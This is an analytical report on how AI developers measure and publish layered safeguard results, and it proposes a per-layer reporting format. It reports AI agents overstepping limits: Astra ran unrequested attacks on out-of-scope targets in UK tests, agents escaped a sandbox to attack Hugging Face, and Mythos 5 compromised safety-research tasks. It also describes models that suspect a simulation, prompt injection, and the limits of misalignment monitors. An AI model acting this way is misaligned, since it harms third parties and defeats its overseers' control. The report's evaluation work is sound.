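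In its launch post, OpenAI quotes the 91.5% figure shortly after listing trained refusals, classifiers, and offline detection of misuse as its layers of defence. The figure covers only the trained refusals, but a reader could easily take it as a result for all three layers.

OpenAI measured its misuse monitor, a two-stage classifier system, on a separate collection of borderline and high-risk conversations, so readers can't tell from the two results how many of the jailbreaks that worked on Astra would also get past the monitor. OpenAI says it trained the biology refusals separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" them. Littlewood and Strigini would call this "separation", which doesn't guarantee that the layers fail independently. OpenAI could check whether they do by recording both layers' results on the same prompts, as it did for its image generator.

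The red-team exercises did test the complete system. Four private organisations attacked it through an interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which are based on how much prohibited help a jailbreak unlocks and how far it weakens the model's abilities. OpenAI's own automated search, which had the advantage of access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks, and OpenAI then added mitigations. Since the interface showed the blocking stage, OpenAI presumably has the data to break down the outside organisations' attacks by layer too.

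### Results with and without a layer

Some cards contain matched pairs, in which the developer runs the same test with a layer on and off.

| Model | Test | Layer switched on | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Prompt injection succeeds within 200 attempts, computer use | Anthropic's safeguards | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Prompt injection succeeds, browser use | Two defences in Auto Mode | 3.7% | 0% |
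| Claude Opus 4.7 | Model reproduces a known software flaw | Cyber safeguards | 73.1% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Model reproduces a known software flaw | Cyber safeguards | 78.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unintended harm in simulated office work | Instruction to ask for confirmation | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unintended harm in simulated office work | Instruction to ask for confirmation | 3.4% | 3.0% |

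The Opus 4.6 card, from February 2026, is the oldest of these. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic broke its results down by product surface, number of attempts and safeguards. On computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, attacks had still failed against 21.4% of targets, so some targets were much harder to attack than others. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt success rate from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, every attack failed even without safeguards, so that test can't show whether safeguards would help there.

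The pair for Opus 5, released in July 2026 and since followed by Opus 5.5, is the clearest recent example. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the 0% holds only when Auto Mode is on, in products such as Claude Cowork. Auto Mode adds one defence that scans incoming data for hidden instructions before the model reads it, and another that blocks dangerous actions before they run.

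This pair shows that the two defences together stopped the attacks that had beaten the model, but it can't show which defence stopped them. The Decoder writes that an attacker has to beat both independently. An attack does have to get past both, but their failures may be correlated. An attack that causes the scanner to misclassify a text as harmless might also cause the second defence to misclassify the resulting action as harmless.

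Sonnet 5 had the better result on its own, at 0.93%. A developer choosing between the two models from that test alone would prefer Sonnet 5, but one who plans to use Auto Mode would need to compare the results with Auto Mode on.

The software-flaw figures come from cozypet, a blogger who read Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8. These tests measure what the model can do, so the fall from 78.8% to 1.0% doesn't show how well the safeguards resist someone trying to evade them. cozypet concludes that the safeguards "bite harder on the newer model", because they removed about 99% of successes for Opus 4.8 and 90% for Opus 4.7. But Anthropic may have changed the safeguards between the two releases, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about the models.

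The confirmation policy is a written instruction to get the user's approval before actions such as purchases, so it only discourages the harmful behaviour. It cut Sol's rate of that behaviour by more than half but barely changed Astra's, and Astra's rate of leaking data rose slightly, from 4.3% to 4.5%. OpenAI had already trained Astra to follow such a policy, which may be why repeating it in the prompt had so little effect. Sol therefore depends heavily on the instruction to keep its rate down, while Astra's rate is low mostly because of the model itself.

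### Comparing one developer's card with another's

Anthropic and OpenAI both report prompt-injection results as the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, but their figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's figures of 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Muse Spark (the best model from another company) and 20.0% for Sol. OpenAI's card gives 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra on what seems to be a version of the same benchmark.

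Sol's two figures differ by seven percentage points, which is more than the gap between Opus 5 and Astra. The two companies may have used different attacks or settings. OpenAI also says that the Astra version had safeguards enabled, but doesn't give Sol's configuration in the same comparison. So the cards give reasonable evidence that Opus 5 and Astra each did better than Sol, but they don't compare Opus 5 fairly with Astra.

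The tested version can vary even within one card. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic generally reports results for the final model, but for many dangerous-capability tests it reports the highest score among the training snapshots tested, including "helpful-only" snapshots without safety training. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst a model could do, but such a score shouldn't appear next to a refusal rate as if both described the same system.

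### What the public receives

Customers of the same developer can receive different layers of defence. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt than through the API (the interface for software developers) without a system prompt. A company that builds its own chatbot on the API doesn't get those instructions and would have to write its own.

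Anthropic found that Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5, had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discuss suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with the problem by changing the claude.ai system prompt, and is working on a training fix for future models. Until then, the improvement is limited to claude.ai.

OpenAI's safeguards vary by customer and by interface. Standard users of GPT-6 Astra complete 2.4% of a set of tasks that involve writing code to demonstrate a security flaw, while verified security professionals with access to the Daybreak Blue programme complete 92%. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk get a version that refuses more. A single figure for the model would leave out at least two of these groups.

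Astra's misalignment monitor checks an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is exceeding the user's instructions, and can pause the conversation. OpenAI doesn't apply the monitor in its Chat Completions API. In another interface, the monitor can send an alert about some requests but can't automatically pause the work. OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes, because it runs alongside the agent and doesn't check each action in advance.

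A developer can also release a system that differs from the one its red team attacked. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. Anthropic stresses that it deployed different classifiers. These are smaller and have a lower target for false positives, so they might be easier to beat. Anthropic also tested release candidates, but the 50-hour figure can't be quoted as the time needed to break the product.

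### The UK test of Astra without its cyber classifiers

On 28 September 2026, UK AISI published a simulated test of how often GPT-6 Astra attacks targets outside the scope of a legitimate security task it is working on. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

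Nobody had asked either model to attack those targets. The classifiers were off, so the result mostly measures the model's own tendency to stay within its task. Astra often went outside its task in these scenarios, which is worrying for anyone who would rely on its training alone.

The percentages count completed attacks, so part of the difference between 29.2% and 6.3% could come from Astra being more capable. Separate attempt rates would show how large that part is.

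The scenarios were also deliberately difficult. According to the summary of the UK test in OpenAI's card, earlier attempts at the task had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention whether internet use was allowed, Astra took prohibited action in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%). When they ruled it out more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500, so the clearer instruction greatly reduced violations but didn't prevent them all. The 12.0% and the 29.2% presumably come from different scenarios or ways of counting.

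Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes this, the test overstates the danger in real use. UK AISI doesn't treat this as reassurance, because in real incidents models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking prohibited actions.

OpenAI's own test of a related behaviour put the two models in the opposite order, so someone who read only one of the tests could be misled about which model stays within its limits. OpenAI gave the models extremely hard security problems and planted an easier target that they weren't authorised to attack. Without cyber safeguards, Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In a slightly updated version, OpenAI reported both attempt and success rates for Sol, which attempted an attack in 59.6% of runs and succeeded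 in 53.0% of runs. Astra again made no attempt. OpenAI cautions that a zero on this test is limited evidence about other tasks.

The 29.2% rate does not measure how often the public product would do the same. If the classifiers blocked 90% of these attacks and had no other effect, the rate in the same scenarios would be about 2.9%; if they blocked 10%, it would be about 26%. Classifiers built to stop malicious users might miss actions by an agent whose user has made a legitimate request, though the misalignment monitor might catch some of those. A customer could also run Astra in a sandbox with no internet connection, where any real attack on an outside target would fail. To estimate the product's rate, testers would have to run the same scenarios with the released safeguards on.

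### Simula's review of system cards

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a review by a centre at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. The reviewers compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed how open and verifiable the reporting was and did not test the models.

Simula found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test software or very large computing budgets, and others on configurations that the public API doesn't offer. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and it credits Anthropic with giving more information than either company about how its models compare with competitors'.

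The reviewers' strongest criticism is about results that got worse. In tests by the UK institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The reviewers also report weaker resistance to prompt injection and poorer handling of self-harm. Anthropic disclosed these results, but the reviewers say it did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

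The criticism about prompt injection depends on which earlier model Mythos 5 is compared with. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on attacks against agents, with scores between the two on coding and computer use. In the figures Schneier quotes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.6% of cases against Mythos 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 could therefore be worse than one predecessor and better than another, and a summary can accurately report either comparison.

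Simula also criticises a safeguard that reduces the model's performance on advanced tasks without the user's knowledge. This makes outside testing harder, because an evaluator who gets a poor answer to a dangerous question may not know whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguard weakened the answer. The evaluator could record a limit of the model that would disappear if Anthropic removed the safeguard.

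Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reports automated content-safety results, including unjustified refusals, as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Readers can tell whether the new model did better than the old one, but not how often either failed, so they can't combine the figures with a classifier's recall to estimate how often the model would fail and the classifier would miss it.

### What official texts ask for

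Three sets of official guidance bear on how developers test safeguards. None prescribes a table of results by layer.

| Text | Results by layer or for the whole system | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute's principles for evaluating misuse safeguards (2025) | Mainly the whole set of safeguards; evidence on single layers can support the case | No |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter (2025) | Both, with depth depending on how much the developer relies on a safeguard | Voluntary to sign, but linked to binding law |
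| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | The system in conditions like those of its deployment | No |

The UK institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* sets out a five-step argument for developers to make. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, collects evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after release, and explains why the evidence and the plan are enough. This suits a system with several layers, because the developer has to say what the layers are for before reporting how well they worked. But the developer largely chooses the evidence, and could support the entire argument with red-team results for the whole system.

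The EU code comes closest to asking for results by layer. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models who sign its safety and security chapter commit to testing how well their safeguards work, including against attackers. They have to test a safeguard more thoroughly if their decision to accept a risk depends on it. If a developer argues that a model is safe to release because a classifier will catch what the model doesn't refuse, it needs good evidence about that classifier. The developer also has to judge whether the risk remaining after all safeguards is acceptable, which requires evidence about the whole system.

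Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate such models, test them adversarially and reduce serious risks whether or not they sign. Following the code is one way to show compliance. Signatories send their detailed reports to the EU's AI Office and have to publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The regulator may therefore see a breakdown that the public doesn't.

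NIST, the US standards agency, asks organisations to measure an AI system under conditions similar to those in which people will use it, and to document the test sets, metrics and tools. Under that standard, a developer that tests Astra with its classifiers off would also need to test it with them on. In January 2026 NIST published draft guidance on choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks for language models. Both documents are voluntary, so a US developer can publish only one merged safety figure without breaking a NIST rule.

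## How to report the results together

Official guidance leaves the format of a safety report to the developer. A useful report describes one configuration, gives results for each prohibited behaviour and each layer, and puts a summary figure at the top with enough detail to interpret it.

### What the report should contain, and why

The report should begin by describing the exact system that the testers used. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes evaluating a "configured system", meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards, and the setting in which it runs. It also proposes giving every result an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. If the developer changes a classifier's threshold, the results for that classifier and for the whole system lapse, but the result for the model alone still holds. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody has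 tested whether the method improves decisions, but recording versions and dates takes little effort.

The report should also state whether each layer is on by default, because customers may run the system with fewer layers than the testers did. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026), a study of security mechanisms in coding agents, sorts mechanisms into those that are absent, those that are off by default, those that one public setting can switch off, and those that stay on. It has a fifth category for mechanisms with too little evidence to classify, and safety reports need this category too.

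For each prohibited behaviour, the report then lists the layers that discourage it, any layer that enforces the ban and with what scope, and the attempt and effect rates. Two rows for the e-mail assistant might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Prohibited behaviour | Discouraged by | Enforced by | Attempts | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending one unapproved message to more than ten outside addresses | Trained refusal, system prompt | Permission check, for calls to the mail tool | 14 of 400 runs | 0 of 400 runs |
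| Writing in another organisation's name | Trained refusal, system prompt, input and output classifiers | Nothing | 9 of 400 runs | 3 of 400 runs |

Showing both rows should keep readers from assuming that the permission check also prevents fraud. The 14 blocked attempts are weak evidence that the check works, since a check that failed 19% of the time would still block all 14 about one time in twenty. The developer should therefore report how many forbidden commands testers sent directly to the check and how many got through.

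Developers can apply a strict standard to the "enforced by" column. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) rates the safeguards of AI agents that trade options. It gives a safeguard only partial credit if it depends on the model following an instruction, is off by default, or can be cleared by the agent.

The scope also has to describe the component as it is deployed. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) discusses the sandbox that OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 before they attacked Hugging Face. The sandbox's tests covered its package registry only as a way to download software, but the deployed registry could also send requests to other servers. A mathematical proof that the tested version was safe would have been valid, but it would not have prevented the escape.

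The next entries are the results for the model alone and for each classifier. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) presents the counts in four columns, one for each possible outcome of a prompt: the classifier blocks the input, the model refuses, the classifier blocks the output, or the user gets an answer. The four counts add up to the number of prompts, so a reader can check that none are missing.

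The model answered 527 of 720 harmful prompts (73.2%) without the classifier and 17 (2.4%) with it screening the inputs. The classifier blocked 698 prompts but reduced the number of answers by only 510, because the model was already refusing many of the prompts it blocked. The report therefore needs to include incremental as well as standalone detection. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that flagging a request the model was about to decline anyway may interrupt a conversation that would have ended harmlessly or send it to human reviewers.

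The report should include false positives beside both detection figures. In the Jev study, the classifier also blocked 24 harmless prompts. The report should also identify the judge and include how often people checked its verdicts. The Jev researchers read the unprotected model's responses to the three harmless prompts it had supposedly refused, and found that one was a good answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties.

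The whole system then needs to be tested against an adaptive attacker, and the report should state the attacker's access and effort. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) is a good model for stating access, though its attacker doesn't adapt over several turns. The attacker sends a single prompt through the ordinary interface and can't see the system's internals. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) did include adaptation. It reran its attack program against the finished safeguard, with the same number of samples and the same three rounds of refinement as before, so a reader knows how hard the attacker tried.

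Account monitoring makes it harder to measure the red team's effort. If the developer keeps banning the red team's accounts, the team spends less time attacking and the results become more erratic. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) suggests letting the red team keep its accounts, telling it when an account would have been banned, and adding hours to its recorded time. A separate test determines how many hours to add for a ban.

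Every rate should appear with its count and an interval, and the report should identify which runs repeat the same test case. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that one configuration allowed harm in 2 of 36 attack runs, but that both were repeats of the same test case. A reader who saw only "5.6%" might think the runs had exposed two separate weaknesses. The study also kept the 24 runs that hit the step limit in its totals. Dropping them would have changed the denominator, and possibly the result.

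Finally, the report should list the cases that the testers excluded or that someone else's filter blocked. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested extra safeguards for biology assistants and recorded the provider's own refusals separately. With Claude Opus 4.8, these refusals affected 33.1% of legitimate biology questions, so no extra safeguard, however well it worked, could have kept refusals of legitimate questions within a 20% limit.

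### Systems A and B again

The two systems from the beginning each let through 20 harmful answers in 1,000 harmful requests. Suppose the testers now record both layers' results for every request. The numbers below are invented, and the ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Model and classifier | June build, blocks scores above 0.3 | June build, blocks scores above 0.9 |
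| Layer that enforces the ban on harmful answers | None | None |
| Harmful answers, model alone | 110 of 1,000 (9.2–13.1%) | 21 of 1,000 (1.4–3.2%) |
| Classifier, standalone detection | 900 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Classifier, incremental detection | 90 of 1,000 | 1 of 1,000 |
| Harmless requests blocked by the classifier | 31 of 1,000 | 2 of 1,000 |
| Harmless requests refused by the whole system | 40 of 1,000 (3.0–5.4%) | 60 of 1,000 (4.7–7.6%) |
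| Attempts: harmful answers written by the model behind its classifier | 20 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Effects: harmful answers that reached the user | 20 of 1,000 (1.3–3.1%) | 20 of 1,000 (1.3–3.1%) |
| Worst of ten categories | Fraud, 9 of 100 | Self-harm, 4 of 100 |
| Adaptive attack, goals achieved | 31 of 50 (48–74%) | 12 of 50 (14–37%) |
| Requests excluded | 60 | 60 |

The testers have now measured how many harmful answers each system would give if its classifier failed (110 for A and 21 for B). A's developer should protect the classifier against faults and work on the model's refusals. If B's developer removed the classifier, the system would give one more harmful answer on this test, but the classifier might matter more against someone who has found a way around the trained refusals.

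In each column, attempts equal effects because neither system has a layer after the model. An output classifier would be the obvious one to add to either system.

In the adaptive attack, two testers used ordinary accounts, couldn't see the classifier's scores, and had up to 100 attempts at each of 50 harmful goals. The results, 62% and 24%, can't be calculated from the rows above them. With the same fixed results, A and B might have ranked in the opposite order here if, for instance, B's model had a well-known weakness that A's didn't.

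The excluded requests also affect B's result. The testers originally sent 1,060 requests, but the company that hosts B's model returned an error for 60 that B's classifier had let through. The testers dropped the same 60 from A's column to keep the comparison fair. Without the host's filter, B's residual on the full set would be between 1.9%, if B's model refused all 60, and 7.5%, if it answered them all. A developer who advertised B as "98% safe" would be relying on another company's filter, which that company could change at any time.

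### Choosing one summary figure

There is a good case for reporting a single overall score. Someone choosing among twenty chatbots won't study twenty tables like this one, and a release committee must decide yes or no. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* notes that a product team that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot, while a regulator often needs public, standardised evidence before the system is in use.

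Users also interact with the whole system, so results for the model alone can make a product look less safe than it is. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026) found that nearly every jailbreak technique it tested could be detected by at least one safety filter, and suggests that earlier studies may have overestimated how well such attacks work in practice.

A single decision doesn't require a single score, however. Mahato accepts a configuration only if it meets several separate conditions. For example, it must stay within a limit on how often it interferes with legitimate questions, and it must interfere more with risky questions than with harmless ones. A release committee could likewise set a separate threshold for each measure, so that a good result on one couldn't compensate for a bad result on another.

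For a headline, developers could choose among at least six figures.

| Candidate | A | B | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average detection of classifier and model | 89.5% | 54% | Equal numbers of harmful answers reach users |
| Product of the layers' miss rates | 1.1% | 1.9% | The layers miss some of the same requests |
| Combined detection | 98% | 98% | Which layer does the work, and the false positives |
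| Failures in the worst category | 9% | 4% | The other nine categories, and the part played by luck |
| End-to-end residual, fixed requests | 2% | 2% | What an attacker who adapts can achieve |
| End-to-end residual, adaptive attack | 62% | 24% | How often ordinary use leads to harm, and which layer failed |

The average is the worst of these. It makes B look far more dangerous than A because B has a weak classifier, even though B hardly needs it.

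More elaborate averages have similar problems. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) combines four sub-scores into a composite "for readers who want one number" and acknowledges the drawbacks. It scales each sub-score so that the best of its twelve models gets 100, so adding a better model can change the other models' scores. Two of the sub-scores have a correlation of 0.996, so the composite counts nearly the same thing twice. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) put seven indicators for ten models on a common scale and had to estimate 13 of the 70 values. It warns that a common scale doesn't make the underlying tests equivalent.

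The product of miss rates gives 10% × 11% = 1.1% for A, about half the true residual. Multiplication is legitimate if each rate applies to what the previous layer let through. Srivastava's formula for expected loss works this way:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given the failure) × average severity of that harm

For A, multiplying 10% by 20%, the share of *passed* requests that the model answers, gives the correct 2%. But the 20% comes from testing the layers together, so this calculation can't replace the end-to-end test.

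Combined detection is 98% for both systems because here it counts the model's refusals as well as the classifier's blocks. If combined detection covers only classifiers, as in OpenAI's image test, it leaves out how often the model fails to refuse. A claim that "at least one filter" detects an attack also has to be about filters that the product runs. The other filters in a researcher's comparison don't protect a buyer, and running them all would block more harmless requests.

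The result for the worst category is a useful warning, because an average can hide large differences between categories. *SAFESHIELD* handled 498 of 600 test cases correctly (83%), but its results ranged from 97% on one kind of hallucination test to 70% on output safety. In *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), 105 of 1,050 attacks on protected agents succeeded. Five of the 53 risk types accounted for 54 of those successes, and 28 types had none. The safeguard in *Defense-as-Skill* cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on privacy from 43.3% to 8.3%, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for attacks in the hardest category.

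The worst category's failure rate is a weak headline result, though, because it depends heavily on chance. If a system fails 2% of the time in each of ten categories, and testers send 100 requests per category, at least one category will show four or more failures about 78% of the time, so B's 4% for self-harm is unremarkable. At least one category would show nine or more failures only about 0.2% of the time, so A probably has a problem with fraud.

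That leaves the end-to-end residual. It measures what gets past all the layers, whatever their correlations, and the adaptive version is the better headline for harms that people will deliberately try to cause. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers still succeed at a high rate even though developers have made their systems more robust. The headline has to state the configuration and the attacker's budget, since more attempts alone can raise the figure greatly. A's headline could be:

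*Two testers with ordinary accounts, who had up to 100 attempts per goal, got harmful answers for 31 of 50 goals (62%, 95% interval 48–74%). System A, June build, classifier threshold 0.3.*

The residual on fixed requests and the share of harmless requests refused should come right after the headline result, followed by the results for each layer. For accidental harm by an agent, where nobody is attacking, the effect rate in realistic tasks is a better headline result.

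The developer should choose the headline and the attacker's budget before testing, since afterwards they will be tempted to pick the most flattering of the six. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) attaches a "methodology stamp" to each scorecard, which records, among other things, whether the researchers registered their plan in advance and whether the assessors were blinded. Buyers still can't compare two developers' headlines unless both used the same goals, budget and judge, which no developer can arrange alone.

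### What one success proves and a better score doesn't

Wu, Zhang and Yu (September 2026) argue that one successful attack proves that harm remains, but a better safeguard score doesn't prove that the deployment is safer.

One successful attack is proof only if the judge correctly labelled the answer harmful and if the attack worked on the configuration that people use.

A better score does not always make a deployment safer. Suppose B's developer releases a new classifier that blocks 500 of the 1,000 harmful requests instead of 100. If the model was already refusing all 400 of the additional requests, recall rises fivefold but users still receive 20 harmful answers. The deployment may even be worse if the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests.

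Harm can also increase while the score improves if the deployment changes. If the residual falls from 2% to 1% but the number of harmful requests grows from 10,000 to 30,000 a month, the number of harmful answers rises from 200 to 300. Giving the model new tools could also make each failure more damaging.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) similarly concludes that a deception detector's past successes are not enough to show that it covers forms of deception nobody has anticipated. It adds that its theorem does not address the average error or the likelihood of a successful attack, so measuring these can still matter greatly to a decision.

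A better score is still evidence of improvement. If the same testers, with the same budget, achieved 31 of 50 goals before an update and 12 after it, the report could say that the update very probably made their kind of attack harder.

### Sentences that claim too much

Mahato includes a table that sets each result beside the strongest claim it supports. Two of the six configurations in the main study passed, and the table attributes both passes to a single effect of the provider rather than to two working safeguards. Both configurations used Claude Opus, and the provider's refusals alone produced a gap of 55.3 percentage points between intervention rates on riskier and harmless questions. The extra safeguards changed that gap by −4.3 points in one configuration and zero in the other. The table also lists real-world outcomes as "not measured", which supports no claim about biological risk.

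The same exercise works for the invented systems.

| Claims too much | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "System A is 98% safe." | "System A gave harmful answers to 20 of 1,000 fixed requests. Nobody adapted the requests to its defences." |
| "System A's model refuses 98% of harmful requests." | "The model refused 89% of the requests on its own. With the classifier, the system stopped 98%." |
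| "System B doesn't need its classifier." | "On these requests, B's classifier prevented one harmful answer. We haven't tested it against attacks that defeat the model's refusals." |
| "Our new classifier makes System B five times safer." | "The new classifier blocks five times as many harmful requests. The number of harmful answers didn't change." |
| "The assistant can't send mass mailings." | "The mail tool rejects any unapproved message to more than ten outside addresses. It doesn't limit the number of messages." |
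| "The assistant never tried to break the rule." | "The rule-breaking action had no effect in 400 runs. The assistant attempted it in 14." |

The better versions are longer, but most of the added words are numbers that the developer already has.

### What detailed reporting costs

Some details would help attackers, most of all the prompts that worked, because anyone can copy them. A list of narrow topics where the classifier is weak or a record of which layer blocked each attempt would also show an attacker where to start.

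The results by layer are less dangerous, though not harmless. A's table shows that its classifier is the layer to defeat. A determined attacker could probably work this out anyway, since the form of a refusal often indicates which layer produced it. A's customers can't easily learn this by themselves, and they need to know that they would receive more than five times as many harmful answers if the classifier stopped working. The case for publishing totals like these therefore seems stronger.

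Researchers differ on how much to publish. Alotaibi and Ahmed published the attack prompts from their experiment, because nobody could reproduce or audit the measurements without them. Their experiment used small models from 2023, and publishing the prompts would be harder to justify for a product with millions of users. Karne published the code, the labels and the monitors' scores, but shares the models' answers only on request.

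A developer could divide a report on a live product in a similar way:

| Public | Auditors only |
|---|---|
| Configuration, with the type of each layer and whether it is on by default | Exact classifier thresholds and full system prompts |
| Counts and intervals for the model, each classifier and the whole system | Each layer's verdict on every test prompt |
| Results for broad categories such as fraud | Results for narrow topics within them |
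| The attacker's access, budget and success rate | The prompts that worked, at least until the developer has fixed the weakness |
| The scope of each permission check | Known ways around it that are still open |

By this division, the example headline for A would leave out the threshold of 0.3 and give the classifier's version instead.

When developers show the full evidence only to auditors, outsiders can no longer contest it, so they need to know at least what the auditors did. Recalculating the residual from raw logs is a much stronger check than reading the developer's summary, and rerunning some of the tests with a layer switched off is stronger still. Srivastava gives every piece of evidence one of four levels of independence, and a public report could do the same for each row that only an auditor has seen in full.

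The testing need not cost much more. Recording both layers' results for system A means running the model on 900 requests that the classifier blocked. This costs little, but the developer then has to store the harmful answers securely. Expert attackers are expensive, so it makes sense for them to spend most of their time on the assembled system and to repeat the attack with a layer turned off only where the release decision depends on that layer.

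The hardest disadvantage to avoid may be commercial. A developer who publishes "110 harmful answers from the model alone" will look worse than a competitor who publishes only "98% safe", even if the competitor's model is weaker. Large customers could remove much of this disadvantage by asking every supplier for the same table.
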